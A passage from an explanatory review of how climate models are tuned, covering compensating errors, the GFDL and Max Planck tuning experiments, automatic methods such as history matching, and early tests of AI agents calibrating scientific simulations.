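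Yet the relation returns, stronger than before, among the models that do match. According to the formula, models that have warmed by the same amount must have forcings proportional to κ − λ, so the more sensitive ones will tend to have less forcing, whatever their makers intended. The correlation is therefore good evidence that models match the record for different reasons, but poor evidence that anyone tuned them to match it. Anyone who runs many versions of a model and keeps those that match past warming will end up with versions whose forcing and sensitivity compensate for each other. An AI agent would too, even if it had never been told to adjust either.

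Hourdin and colleagues mention groups that select in this way by no longer changing a sensitive parameter once the warming looks right, or, without changing any parameter, by leaving out an uncertain process because the model does well without it. According to Knutti, only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included the effect of aerosols on how long clouds last. To see what the missing cooling might do, he strengthened the aerosol forcing in a simpler climate model by 0.5 watts per square metre. The simulated warming no longer matched the observations, and he would have had to raise the average sensitivity from about 3.2 to at least 5.2 kelvin to restore the match.

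Mauritsen and Roeckner write that modellers at the Max Planck Institute long saw no reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds to their model, because its historical warming seemed reasonable without them.

### The right warming with the wrong droplets

The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) ran the clearest experiment on how tuning can change the forcing. Its CMIP5 model, CM3, was its first coupled model to include aerosol effects on clouds. Cloud droplets form on aerosol particles, so a polluted cloud has more and smaller droplets. It reflects more sunlight and is slower to rain.

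In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) changed uncertain cloud parameters in CM3 to create a warmer version, CM3w, and a colder one, CM3c. They ran each from 1860 to 2005. All three versions reach the desired radiation balance and have nearly indistinguishable climates for 1981 to 2000, but their simulated histories are very different.

| Version | Cooling by aerosols through clouds | Warming over the twentieth century |
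|---|---|---|
| CM3w | About 0.6 W/m² weaker than in CM3 | 0.57 °C |
| CM3 | | 0.22 °C |
| CM3c | About 0.6 W/m² stronger than in CM3 | Almost none |
| Observations | | 0.53–0.59 °C |

The warming formula explains most of the difference in warming between CM3 and CM3w. Forster and colleagues found that κ − λ is 1.5 in CM3, so changing the forcing by 0.6 watts per square metre should change the warming by 0.4 kelvin. The actual difference is 0.35 kelvin.

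All the altered parameters stayed within the range that other GFDL models use. In *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, a conference abstract on the experiments, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy conclude that the twentieth-century warming a model produces is largely tunable.

CM3w is the version of the model that best matches past warming, largely because of the droplet size at which its clouds start to rain. Aerosol pollution shrinks cloud droplets, which can delay rain, so the cloud holds more water and cools the planet more. CM3w's small threshold weakens this effect because clouds rain readily even in polluted air. Hourdin and colleagues report that the threshold is smaller than observations support. Part of the evidence comes from *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations* (Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens, 2013), which checked the model's rain formation against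 satellite data. More realistic thresholds match past warming less well because they allow aerosols to cancel much of the century's warming.

GFDL had already frozen CM3 when the team ran these tests, so the CMIP5 version is the one that warmed by only 0.22 degrees. According to Mauritsen and Roeckner, the laboratory took the temperature record into account when it tuned both the aerosol forcing and the sensitivity of a later model.

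Jing and Suzuki (2018), in *The Impact of Process-Based Warm Rain Constraints on the Aerosol Indirect Effect*, found the same conflict in another laboratory's model, the Japanese MIROC5.2. They replaced the whole formula for rain formation instead of adjusting a threshold. In satellite data, clouds with droplets smaller than 10 micrometres in radius hardly ever rain, but the model's standard formula made them rain. With that formula, doubling the number of droplets cuts the rate of rain formation by half at most. With the replacement, the rate varies with the number of droplets to the power −1.79, so doubling the number cuts the rate to about 29 per cent of its original value. This brought the small-droplet clouds much closer to the satellite data.

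Jing and Suzuki scaled the new formula to keep the preindustrial energy budget about the same, and preindustrial clouds and rainfall also remained similar. But the cooling aerosols cause by changing clouds grew from 1.06 to 3.05 watts per square metre, enough to offset much of the last century's greenhouse warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated this cooling at 0.45 at the time, with an upper limit of 1.2.

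Someone could tune other parameters until the cooling shrank again. Jing and Suzuki resist this because they think the model lacks some of the processes by which real clouds lose water in polluted air. They also traced much of the excess cooling to the way rain washes aerosols out of the air. In the model, less rain leaves more aerosols, which suppress rain further. When they switched off this loop, the cooling fell to 1.00 watt per square metre. The standard formula's premature rain had been offsetting errors elsewhere. A tuner who looked only at the energy budget and the temperature record would have had no reason to replace the formula.

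### From 7 kelvin to 2.8

GFDL's experiment altered the forcing, while the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology altered its model's response to forcing. Mauritsen and Roeckner openly describe how the institute's team did this.

After CMIP5, the team discovered programming errors in its atmosphere model that affected energy conservation and the treatment of partly cloudy grid cells. It corrected them and finished the new version in October 2013. Shortly afterwards, it found that the climate sensitivity had doubled from 3.5 to about 7 kelvin. In the corrected model, low clouds over the tropics dissipated rapidly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight and caused further warming. The errors had apparently helped keep the sensitivity plausible.

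The previous model already warmed more than the real world, and the new one was bound to do worse. The team did not want to put the errors back, and had no adjustable aerosol scheme at the time to offset the warming. It decided to lower the model's climate sensitivity to about 3 kelvin. When this proved difficult, the modellers discussed an upper limit of 4 kelvin. They would probably have rejected anything below 2. Mauritsen and Roeckner say the target reflected the team's collective experience in 2014, rather than a detailed calculation of the link to historical warming or an attempt to determine the Earth's true sensitivity.

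Measuring sensitivity in the coupled model takes weeks or months, too slow for trial and error. The team used a shortcut:

1. Run the atmosphere model for ten years over observed sea surface temperatures.
2. Run it again with the sea surface 4 kelvin warmer everywhere.
3. Divide the change in the energy balance by the warming to estimate λ.
4. Multiply the old model's known sensitivity by the ratio of the old λ to the new one.

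The corrected model's λ was about half the old one, which led to the estimate of 7 kelvin. Both runs could finish overnight. The method leaves out melting sea ice and assumes that the forcing from carbon dioxide stays the same, but it was accurate enough to guide the tuning. At one point it gave an estimate of nearly 5 kelvin, and a full coupled run gave 4.8.

The most effective control was the rate at which shallow convective clouds mix with the surrounding air. In the 7-kelvin version, nearly all the low cloud lay in the bottom kilometre of the atmosphere. In a warmer climate, convection carries more moisture out of that layer, and the cloud there shrinks. Stronger mixing puts more moisture into the layer above, where more cloud can form, so the gains there roughly offset the losses below as the climate warms. The team first increased the mixing rate tenfold, which lowered the sensitivity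 without making other aspects of the model worse.

Adjusting two other controls had unwanted side effects. The first was the amount of ice a cloud must contain before its ice crystals start to grow at the expense of its liquid droplets. Lowering this threshold puts more ice in today's clouds, so warming turns more ice into liquid, which reflects more sunlight and limits the warming. But icier clouds also let more summer sunlight through to the Arctic, and the sea ice became too thin. The second was the relative humidity at which clouds start to form. Lowering it reduced the sensitivity but also dried out tropical land, for reasons the team could not explain.

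These side effects nearly made the tuning fail. The team had earlier changed both settings in the opposite direction to thicken the sea ice and bring more rain to tropical land. When it reversed those changes to lower the sensitivity from nearly 5 kelvin, both problems came back. It reached a compromise after finding another setting, which encouraged low cloud to form beneath layers of warmer air. The finished model has a sensitivity of about 2.8 kelvin.

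The tuning met its goal. Mauritsen and Roeckner compared 100 historical simulations from one version of the model and 10 from the next with the observed warming, and on average both versions follow it very closely. But the team placed no constraints on the individual feedbacks, which Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge may differ from independent estimates. These feedbacks, from low clouds, icy clouds, water vapour, snow and so on, add up to λ. Tuning only the total can leave one feedback too strong and another too weak, so their errors can still cancel out.

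An automatic search could have repeated the overnight test many more times than the team did, but the resulting sensitivity would have given it no reason to choose the mixing rate over the ice threshold. The team knew of then-unpublished research linking low-level mixing to cloud feedback, and was also watching the sea ice and the rain.

### What would have happened with strong aerosols instead

Mauritsen and Roeckner also worked out what would have happened if the team had kept the high sensitivity and compensated with aerosols. They used a simple two-layer model of the surface and deep ocean that closely matches the full model. With a sensitivity of 7 kelvin and nothing else changed, the simple model warmed by about 0.5 kelvin more than observed. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre brought the overall warming back to about the observed level.

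The compensated model got the timing of the warming wrong, though. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the model was colder than the real world from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Several CMIP6 models with high climate sensitivity have the same fault. A tuner who compares the whole temperature curve with observations can therefore detect some compensation that they would miss by comparing only the total warming. The planet's energy surplus is less useful for detecting compensation. In 2011 it was 0.76 watts per square metre in the standard version and 0.80 in the compensated one, both within the uncertainty of the observed 0.71.

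A model with a high sensitivity can still match past warming if its oceans warm in a pattern that temporarily helps the planet lose heat. Mauritsen and Roeckner regard this as the one remaining way to combine the two, although it is hard for a tuner to control.

They suspect that other centres have also encountered very sensitive models. Because sensitivity is −F/λ, modest random variations in λ produce a long tail of high values, yet CMIP3 and CMIP5 contain fewer such models than expected. This could be chance, but centres may also have discarded some models before publication. If so, part of the agreement between published models and past warming comes from unrecorded selection.

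### Is compensation harmful?

Dommenget and Rezny (2018), in *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models*, argue that a tuned model may reproduce the past better without coming any closer to the true physics, and that its projections will not improve significantly. They ran ensembles of a simplified climate model, the Globally Resolved Energy Balance model, with altered physics, and found that tuning had limited skill on average. The climate system is complex, computing time is limited, and there are too few observations to determine the parameters.

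Dommenget and Rezny also argue that tuning does damage by linking errors in different parts of a model. Suppose a tuner brightens the clouds to offset sea ice that is too dark. If a colleague later corrects the ice, the simulated planet will become too cold, and the correction will look like a mistake. Dommenget and Rezny suggest reconsidering flux correction, the older practice of artificially adding or removing heat. It takes fewer resources, is more transparent and doesn't link errors in this way. In their experiments it performed well in most respects, though not all. Two years earlier, in *The development of climate models*, Dommenget (2016) took a stronger position. He expected tuning to fail, and flux correction or no tuning to do better in nearly every respect.

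Their model is far simpler than those that climate centres use, and they call the work a pilot study, so it can't establish how much tuning helps a full climate model. Their point about linked errors has better support, since MIROC5.2 behaved this way when its rain formula improved. Hourdin and colleagues also accept it. They write that the more heavily a team has tuned a model, the harder it becomes to show that a better parameterization is an improvement, and weather forecasting centres have known this for decades.

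They nevertheless defend some compensation as unavoidable and even desirable in current models. The global energy balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a watt per square metre, but many of a model's approximations are much cruder. For example, modellers often save computing time by not recalculating radiation at every time step, which can cause an error of several watts. They have to offset such errors somehow, and can do so by adjusting an uncertain cloud parameter within its plausible range.

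Hourdin and colleagues add the condition that the final values must also be acceptable in studies of individual processes and on process-oriented metrics, which measure how well a model represents one physical process. CM3w and the standard rain formula in MIROC5.2 fail this condition. The Max Planck model is harder to judge because separate research supported a role for the mixing rate, but the team chose the humidity and ice settings as compromises.

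Knutti defends the correlation between forcing and sensitivity on other grounds. Scientists who fit a simple climate model to observations expect many combinations of parameters to work, and expect those parameters to be correlated. He sees no reason to be alarmed when the same thing happens across complex models, as long as people read the projections as depending partly on past warming. This leaves open whether past warming can still be used to test the models. He also warns that a model isn't necessarily correct if it reproduces only the century's global temperature.

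Knutti's argument works best for a collection of models that covers the plausible combinations of sensitivity and forcing, and he concedes that the CMIP3 models probably don't cover the full range. It is little help to someone who has tuned a single model and has only one combination. Hourdin and colleagues propose deliberately producing other combinations. A centre could build versions with very high and very low sensitivity, adjust the aerosol forcing in each until it matched the observed warming, and then run them for the last ice age or for the Pliocene, a warm period several million years ago. If a version failed to reproduce the climate of that period, the result would help to rule out its combination.

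## Do automatic tuning methods prevent overtuning?

Automatic tuning methods prevent overtuning only if someone specifies how much error to expect in the observations and in the model's equations. Overtuning means fitting the targets more closely than those errors justify, at the expense of whatever the tuner did not target. Modellers can overtune by hand, and a numerical method can do it faster. Some methods search for the parameter values with the best score, while others rule out values that observations contradict and keep the rest. In their 2017 survey, Hourdin and colleagues say that statisticians developed methods that account for uncertainty because of overtuning.

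### Searching for the best score

Score minimization turns the mismatch between model and observations into a single number, then searches for the parameter values that make it smallest. A common score is

score = (1/N) Σ ((simulated − observed) / σ)²

where N is the number of targets and σ is the error that the modeller expects in each one. A score of about 1 means that the typical miss is as large as the expected error.

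Suppose a model's sea ice reflects too little sunlight, so the planet absorbs 3 watts per square metre too much even when every cloud parameter is correct. If σ covers only the uncertainty of the satellite data, the correct cloud parameters get a poor score, and the search moves to incorrect ones that make the clouds reflect the extra 3 watts. If σ also covers structural error, the correct values get an acceptable score, but a search that stops only at the minimum will still move away from them. The same applies to any optimiser that minimises the score, including a language-model agent.

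*Calibrating the GAMIL3-1° climate model using a derivative-free optimization method* (Liang, Tett and colleagues, 2025) shows how quick such a search can be. GAMIL3 is a Chinese atmosphere model, and the team tuned ten of its parameters to 34 targets, most of them regional averages. The algorithm ran the model once with the starting values and once more for each parameter, changing only that one. From these 11 runs it estimated how every target responds to every parameter, then moved to the values that should score best. After 18 more runs, the score had fallen from about 7.5 to 3.5 (lower is better), and the model was closer to observations on 24 of the 34 targets. A second search, with twenty parameters, took a total of 31 runs, reached a score of 2.87 and brought the model closer to observations on 25 targets.

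Their σ included observational error and natural variability but not structural error. For most targets, the team estimated observational error from the difference between two data sets. It estimated natural variability from 20 runs that differed only by a minute change in the starting temperatures. Even the best settings scored close to 3, so the remaining misses were larger than observational error and natural variability could explain.

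To save time, every run in the search covered only 2011. Liang and colleagues then ran the tuned model for 2005 to 2014. Air temperature in the middle of the atmosphere, reflected sunlight and the net energy balance all stayed better than before tuning, but air pressure over the tropical oceans did not. In the ten-parameter version, it was more than 20 standard errors better than in the untuned model for 2011, but more than 10 standard errors worse over the ten years. They suspect that the search fitted the peculiarities of 2011, a La Niña year, when the tropical Pacific was cooler than usual. Their estimate of natural variability could not have prevented this, because all 20 runs used for it had the same sea surface temperatures from 2011.

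Repeating the ten-parameter search from three random starting points gave similar scores, but some parameters finished almost anywhere in their plausible range. One of the three tuned versions matched mid-atmosphere temperature best but did worse on surface temperature and rainfall over land. A single search would have returned one of these settings without showing that the others scored about as well.

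The ten- and twenty-parameter versions also differed in how they balanced the energy budget. When coupled to an ocean, the untuned model kept losing heat, while both tuned versions settled at a surplus of about 2 watts per square metre. About 1.4 of that comes from the atmosphere model's failure to conserve energy. One version reached the surplus mainly by reflecting less sunlight, and the other mainly by radiating less heat. Liang and colleagues see no clear sign of overfitting, because both versions produce a reasonable coupled climate with more realistic sea surface temperatures. But the two versions can't both have the right clouds, and the score doesn't show which is closer.

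### What people still decide

Even a fully automatic search depends on decisions that people make beforehand. GAMIL3's developers chose the parameters, their plausible ranges and the starting values. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the German ICON atmosphere model. The team set the search to accept a setting that scores up to 25 per cent worse than the best one if its energy surplus is between 0.5 and 1 watt per square metre. The team also adjusted two humidity thresholds by hand before the last stage of tuning the standard version of the model, which improved the final score from 3.78 to 3.52.

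Hourdin and colleagues accept that modellers who tune by hand also overtune, but think blind trust in an automatic tool may be riskier. Some expert judgement is hard to express as a score or an uncertainty, and a modeller who accepts the tool's answer without question never uses that judgement. The Max Planck team used such judgement when it watched its model's sea ice and tropical rain while lowering the model's climate sensitivity.

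Automatic methods also have advantages. They are easier to repeat, and they change many parameters together, whereas someone who changes one or two at a time can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. When Grundner and colleagues tuned the standard ICON model both ways, the typical error in cloud cover was 11.7 percentage points for the automatic version and 12.6 for the hand-tuned one. This is weak evidence against the warning, because the hand-tuning amounted to small changes in three parameters and the team checked the automatic result by examining maps of it.

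### A better formula that scores worse

Overtuning also makes a model harder to improve, because a correction can upset the balance of errors that earlier tuning created. Grundner and colleagues measured this effect in ICON with a new equation for cloud cover, which an algorithm had derived from simulations on a much finer grid. They tuned ICON once with its old cloud scheme and once with the new equation, then swapped the two and, in each case, retuned only the parameters of the scheme they had just swapped in.

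| Cloud scheme | Rest of the model tuned for | Error in cloud cover (percentage points) | Error in reflected sunlight (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old scheme | 11.66 | 11.41 |
| New | Old scheme | 9.71 | 12.22 |
| New | New scheme | 9.87 | 11.30 |
| Old | New scheme | 11.59 | 14.64 |

(Errors are root-mean-square errors over the globe.)

In the model tuned for the old scheme, the new equation produced much better clouds but made reflected sunlight worse. A team that judged it by reflected sunlight alone would have rejected it. After the whole model was retuned in the same way as the old one, the new equation gave slightly better results for reflected sunlight too.

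Hourdin and colleagues' remedy is to give measures of the overall climate no more weight than process-oriented metrics, so that better clouds count in a formula's favour even while the energy budget is temporarily worse. *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning* sets a stricter standard. To prove that new formulas are better than old ones, a team should find at least one setting of the new formulas that beats every possible setting of the old ones. Nobody can check that by hand, but automatic tuning at least allows a team to give both versions a similar chance, as Grundner and colleagues did with 830 runs for the new scheme and 953 for the old. Retuning can therefore remove an obstacle that earlier tuning created, provided that the team has the resources to retune for every new formula.

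### Ruling values out instead

History matching asks which parameter values the observations contradict, and doesn't look for a best one. It works in rounds:

1. The modellers choose the parameters and their plausible ranges, and draw a sample of settings spread evenly across them. A common rule is ten settings per parameter.
2. They run the climate model at each setting.
3. They use the results to train an emulator. For each prediction it also gives an uncertainty, which is larger far from the existing runs.
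4. They apply the emulator to a very large number of new settings, often hundreds of thousands, and calculate how implausible each one is.
5. They discard the settings whose implausibility is above 3.
6. They run the climate model at a sample of the remaining settings, retrain the emulator and repeat, until new rounds stop shrinking the region that is left.

The implausibility of a setting is

I = |observation − emulator mean| / √(observational variance + structural variance + emulator variance)

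A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so I is the miss measured in standard deviations of the combined expected error. The usual limit is 3 because at least 95 per cent of values in any single-peaked distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

Suppose that satellites measure 240 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight, and the emulator predicts 248 for some setting. The standard deviations are 2 for the observation, 3 for structural error and 1 for the emulator. Then

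I = |240 − 248| / √(2² + 3² + 1²) = 8 / 3.74 ≈ 2.1

and the setting stays. If the modellers leave out the structural term,

I = 8 / √(2² + 1²) = 8 / 2.24 ≈ 3.6

and they discard it. That would be a mistake, because a fault elsewhere in the model could easily account for much of the miss, and the setting might be the one with the right clouds.

The method protects against overtuning in two ways. First, it doesn't rank the settings that survive. A setting that predicts exactly 240 is no better than the one that predicts 248, so the modeller has no reason to prefer values that match the observations because errors cancel. Second, it can reject every setting, whereas a score minimizer would still return a best one. If every setting has an implausibility above 3, the structural error must be larger than the modellers assumed, and they should look for a fault in the equations.

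The emulator term also makes the method more cautious. If the emulator's standard deviation in the example were 6 instead of 1, the value of I would fall to 1.1, and the setting would be kept until new runs nearby had made the prediction more reliable. Leaving this term out can also cause overtuning, and Hourdin and colleagues note in their survey that some score-minimizing studies do so by treating the emulator's prediction as if it were the model's output. Training a good emulator can take a lot of computing, but their survey describes one for the British model HadCM3 that needed only 16 runs of the full model, because the team combined them with many runs of a coarser version.

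### The error nobody can measure

The main weakness of history matching is that nobody knows the structural error well. Modellers can estimate observational error by comparing data sets, and the emulator provides an estimate of its own uncertainty. To measure structural error, they would have to know how far the model would be from reality with the best parameter values, which are what they are trying to find.

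In the example, the choice of structural standard deviation determines whether the setting at 248 is kept or rejected and how wide a range of predictions remains.

| Structural standard deviation (W/m²) | Implausibility of the setting at 248 | Predictions that survive (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 233 to 247 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 233 to 247 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 229 to 251 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 209 to 271 |

The method discards a setting that may be right if the term is 0 or 1, and keeps models that would be useless for simulating today's climate if the term is 10. Modellers usually set a tolerance by judgement, as the IPSL team did for its CMIP6 targets.

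Tests on simple models can't show whether automatic tuning prevents overtuning. Researchers often test tuning methods on Lorenz-96, a small set of equations that behaves a little like the atmosphere. They generate artificial observations with known parameter values and check whether the method recovers those values. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* points out that one such test doesn't show what happens when the equations are wrong as well as the parameter values. *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models* applies history matching to a version of Lorenz-96 with a fast and a slow part, again with artificial observations. Even with the correct equations, more than one set of parameter values remained plausible, and the method worked well only if experts had chosen sensible parameter ranges at the start.

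Some recent applications omit the structural term. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, describe a method inspired by history matching whose implausibility measure includes only the emulator's variance. The team set the implausibility limit in each round to keep a fixed number of settings, and checked afterwards whether the finished model fell within the spread of the observations. As the emulator improves, such a measure increasingly favours settings that match the observed average exactly, so it behaves more like score minimization.

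| Application | Runs | Observational error | Natural variability | Structural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMIL3 | 29 or 31 | In the score | In the score | Left out |
| ICON with the new cloud equation | 830, mostly two days long | As a target range | Wider range for shorter runs | Left out |
| ICON-A, inspired by history matching | 199 | Only in the final check | Left out | Left out |

The target ranges that Grundner and colleagues used are a partial safeguard against overtuning. Once a quantity lies within the range that several observational products span, fitting it more closely doesn't improve the score. Their final scores also hint at structural error. After similar tuning, the best (lowest) score was 3.52 with the old cloud scheme and 1.77 with the new one. With both schemes, it was hard to get enough cloud over the south-eastern Pacific while keeping the energy balance correct.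 A conflict between targets that persists however the parameters change suggests a fault in the equations, and here a better equation reduced the conflict.

### Testing the clouds before the climate

Process-based tuning reduces the dependence on global targets by first applying history matching to individual cloud processes. As with the IPSL rain threshold, the modellers compare a single column of the model with large-eddy simulations. They use simulations instead of observations because clouds are hard to measure at the necessary resolution in space and time, as *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* explains. Only parameter values that pass this test go on to the global model, so the modellers can no longer fix the energy balance with values that produce unrealistic clouds in the test cases.

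Fleur Couvreux and colleagues described the method in a companion paper to Hourdin's process-based study and used it on the turbulence scheme of the French model ARPEGE-Climat. Hourdin and colleagues then applied it to the IPSL atmosphere model in two trials. In the first, they tuned three parameters that the team routinely adjusts for the global climate. Using only the single-column tests, they arrived at values very close to those the team had found through long hand-tuning. In the second, they added model levels near the ground and also tuned parameters that modellers had always kept fixed because there were too many combinations to explore by hand. The clouds improved in the single-column cases, and the global tuning was as good as that of the CMIP6 version.

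The agreement in the first trial is encouraging, because the hand-tuners had worked mostly from global radiation and the new method from individual clouds. But the agreement isn't fully independent evidence, since the same team had also used large-eddy simulations to develop the formulas and check its hand-tuning. The saving in labour is clearer, because for each of the 15 hand-tuned versions the team had varied three to ten parameters one at a time, and had repeated this up to five times.

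Large-eddy simulations have their own structural errors, as Balaji and colleagues point out, so a column model can be tuned too closely to them as well. They also say that early results with very simple models suggest compensating errors may survive when modellers tune a coupled system by history matching, although the method may help to diagnose them.

### How the tuned models did on what nobody targeted

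If a method overtunes, quantities that it did not target should get worse. The ICON-A team checked for this. It first tuned six parameters to global radiation, cloud cover and water vapour, using 30 one-year runs to train the emulator. One further round of 29 runs produced a setting with a balanced energy budget but too little cloud. A different set of seven parameters, tested in another 60 runs, could produce enough cloud, but the energy budget varied so widely that the team judged further rounds would take too much computing. It returned to the earlier setting and made 80 ten-year runs to tune the winds as well.

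The team then checked five quantities it had not targeted: surface temperature, rainfall, sea-level pressure, cloud ice and cloud water. Most were within the spread of the observations, and the team concluded that it had not overtuned. This check is fairly weak, because all five are global averages, in which regional errors can cancel, and surface temperature can hardly go wrong in runs that prescribe sea temperature. One target, the wind's drag on the Southern Ocean, got worse. Its error rose from about 0.005 newtons per square metre in an older hand-tuned version to about 0.02, or roughly 15 per cent of the observed value. Overall, the new version was about as good as the hand-tuned one, which had a grid twice as coarse.

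The ICON version with the new cloud equation also did better in regions it was not tuned to match. Its only targets for cloud cover were the global average and a region off South America, yet its error was 76 per cent lower over the Southern Ocean and 24 per cent lower off California than that of the automatically tuned old scheme. The equation accounts for most of the improvement, because it also improved cloud cover in the model tuned for the old scheme. But over Canada and Greenland, where the old scheme already had too much cloud, the new one had up to 23 per cent more. Better cloud cover also did little to improve the energy budget, as the error in reflected sunlight fell by only 0.11 watts per square metre.

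Modellers at the NASA Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) kept a collection of settings. In *Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)*, Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to emulate how 36 model outputs depend on 45 parameters. They used it to sample settings in proportion to their probability given the observations, a Bayesian alternative to ruling values out. Their method accounts for disagreements between satellite products, and these disagreements strongly influenced important parameters, including the fall speed of cloud ice. A tuner who trusted a single product would have reached different values and been too confident in them.

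The calibrated versions simulated shallow clouds and Amazon rainfall better, with no loss of accuracy in radiation. Neither the default values nor a search through evenly spread settings had achieved this. The rainfall result is only partly independent evidence against overtuning, because every version had to agree broadly with many measures of the water cycle. Elsaesser and colleagues also found that many parameters that seemed unimportant in the first set of runs were needed to satisfy all the constraints together. A modeller who fixed them early to save computing time would have missed these settings.

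In 2017, Hourdin and colleagues thought automatic tuning was still far from routine use for CMIP at the major centres. GISS has since used two of its automatically tuned settings in CMIP6 submissions, and the journal editor Tapio Schneider (2025) describes the work as moving from theoretical research to practical application.

Modelling centres still normally contribute only one or two configurations each. Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, and ask how much uncertainty the selection leaves out. Using history matching, they found a set of configurations of the IPSL model that were as good as the hand-tuned CMIP6 version. If a centre publishes only one of them, readers can't tell how much the projections depend on that choice.

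## How well do AI agents calibrate scientific models so far?

AI agents can already match a chosen target with few simulations, and in published tests on a cosmological simulation and a cancer model they used fewer than a standard optimiser. But these tests give little evidence that the resulting parameters are right. In the one study where the true values were known, some of the agent's values ended further from the truth than they began. A search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no agent that had tuned a full global climate model, though a climate centre could have tried it without publishing.

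### What agents have done with climate models

Agents have worked on parts of the calibration process. They wrote most of the legoESM code, but Gentine and colleagues fitted the model's parameters mainly by gradient descent and left the full calibration of its atmosphere for later. In the benchmark *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), agents built models of El Niño from 35 years of observations, some of which rival a published model. *TianJi-Environ* (2026) describes agents that test explanations of atmospheric phenomena by running experiments with WRF-Chem, a model of weather and air chemistry. The paper notes that most other agents in Earth science make predictions or analyse data.

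*Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes the work closest to tuning a global model. These emulators are neural networks that stand in for a whole atmosphere or ocean model, and many were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They have up to about a billion weights, none with a physical label. Under human direction, the agents recorded predictions before running the tests and checked one another's findings.

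In the DLESyM emulator, air near the Arctic surface was 5.8 to 7.1 kelvin too warm. Editing the ocean network reduced this error to between 0.5 and 2 kelvin and cut the error in global near-surface temperature by 35 to 38 per cent in five runs. But each edited run failed 9 to 26 of 80 climate checks. For most of these checks, a run failed if an error in the seasonal cycle grew by more than a tenth. European seas became half a degree cooler in summer and the air over the Sahel became drier, which took the emulator further from ERA5 in both regions. People who tune climate models by hand would recognise this pattern of a better global score but worse results in some regions.

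Pantiukhin and colleagues also compared their edits with random changes and simple corrections, which weakened several of the results. In one emulator, two out of three random edits reduced the rainfall error more than the designed edit did. In Pangu-Weather, an emulator whose forecasts drift too cold, an edit reduced the average cold error after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 kelvin. But adding a fixed amount of warming after every step worked at least as well in 10-day forecasts. Pantiukhin and colleagues conclude that a smaller error doesn't show that an edit has fixed the cause of the error.

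Short tests also predicted the long-term climate poorly. Before a set of year-long runs, the team made 41 predictions based on the emulator's response over six hours, and 12 were correct.

### Fewer runs than an optimiser

Two of the calibration studies compare an agent with Bayesian optimisation, which fits an emulator to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next setting.

Tirapongprasert and Ho compared an AI agent with an optimiser at calibrating MP-Gadget, a simulation of how dark matter, gas, stars and black holes evolve. Five of its twelve parameters describe the universe as a whole, and the other seven describe how galaxies and black holes push gas around. The target was the matter power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale. A run succeeded when its average squared error, divided by the expected noise, fell below 1. Over 20 experiments with different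 true parameters, the agent needed a median of 8.5 simulations (68 per cent interval 6.0 to 14.1), and the optimiser needed 17.5 (14.4 to 24.2).

But the agent had three aids that the optimiser lacked: the source code, the quick approximate calculation, which it could use freely and which covered the five cosmological parameters, and a guide linking each kind of mismatch to the parameter most likely to correct it. The optimiser spent its first five runs on random settings. Tirapongprasert and Ho have not yet tested how much each aid contributed. Their result shows that written knowledge can reduce the number of simulations needed, but not that a language model searches better than an optimiser given the same help.

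In the cancer study, Gómez-Guillén and colleagues gave the agent a budget of 16 model runs and a Bayesian optimiser called BAxUS a budget of 110, then compared the best fits. They did not measure how many runs each method needed to reach the same accuracy. Over ten repeats, the agent's median error was about 27 times lower than BAxUS's when the parameters could vary freely, but the two methods did about equally well when the parameters had to obey a clinical rule. The agent also took four to seven times as long, because the language model is much slower than the cancer model. Saving runs would matter far more with a climate model, where the simulation takes most of the time.

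The log of one calibration shows how the agent used its knowledge. The ten parameters are the yearly probabilities, for ten age groups, that a precancerous lesion heals by itself. With all ten at the starting value of 0.4, the model produced about 23 per cent too little cancer. The agent reasoned that lesions were healing too often and lowered all ten values to 0.25, but the model then produced about a fifth too much cancer in several age groups. The agent's next guess reduced the error score by a factor of 16, and with its last guess the model typically missed the observed cancer rate by about 0.3 per cent.

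By the same arithmetic, the optimiser typically misses by about 1.3 per cent. The agent's 27-fold advantage is therefore a difference of about one percentage point, measured against a curve that researchers pooled from separate studies of a rare disease. The score does not account for uncertainty in that curve. If the curve is wrong by more than 1 per cent, which is likely, the agent's extra accuracy is overtuning.

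### The right output from the wrong parameters

Tirapongprasert and Ho generated each target by running the simulator with parameter values that they hid from the agent. They could therefore check the agent's answers against the true values, which nobody can do for the real climate. In the two successful runs for which they show results, some parameters ended further from their true values than they started, even though the simulated spectrum matched the target to within the noise.

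This is unusually direct evidence of compensating errors. Climate scientists have to infer such errors from separate evidence, such as satellite measurements of cloud brightness, and can rarely rule out a fault in the equations. Here the same equations produced both the target and the trial runs, so there was no structural error. If a parameter is wrong but the spectrum is right, either the spectrum hardly depends on that parameter or an error in another parameter offsets it.

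The agent's instructions warn of one such offset. Winds from galaxies and energy from black holes move gas and weaken clustering at small scales. A parameter called σ8 sets how strongly matter clusters overall, and a value below the true one can imitate much of this weakening. As an invented example, let the true σ8 be 0.80 and let the winds weaken small-scale clustering by 10 per cent. Clustering strength is roughly proportional to the square of σ8, so

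true values: 0.80² × 0.90 = 0.576

wrong values: 0.76² × 1.00 = 0.578

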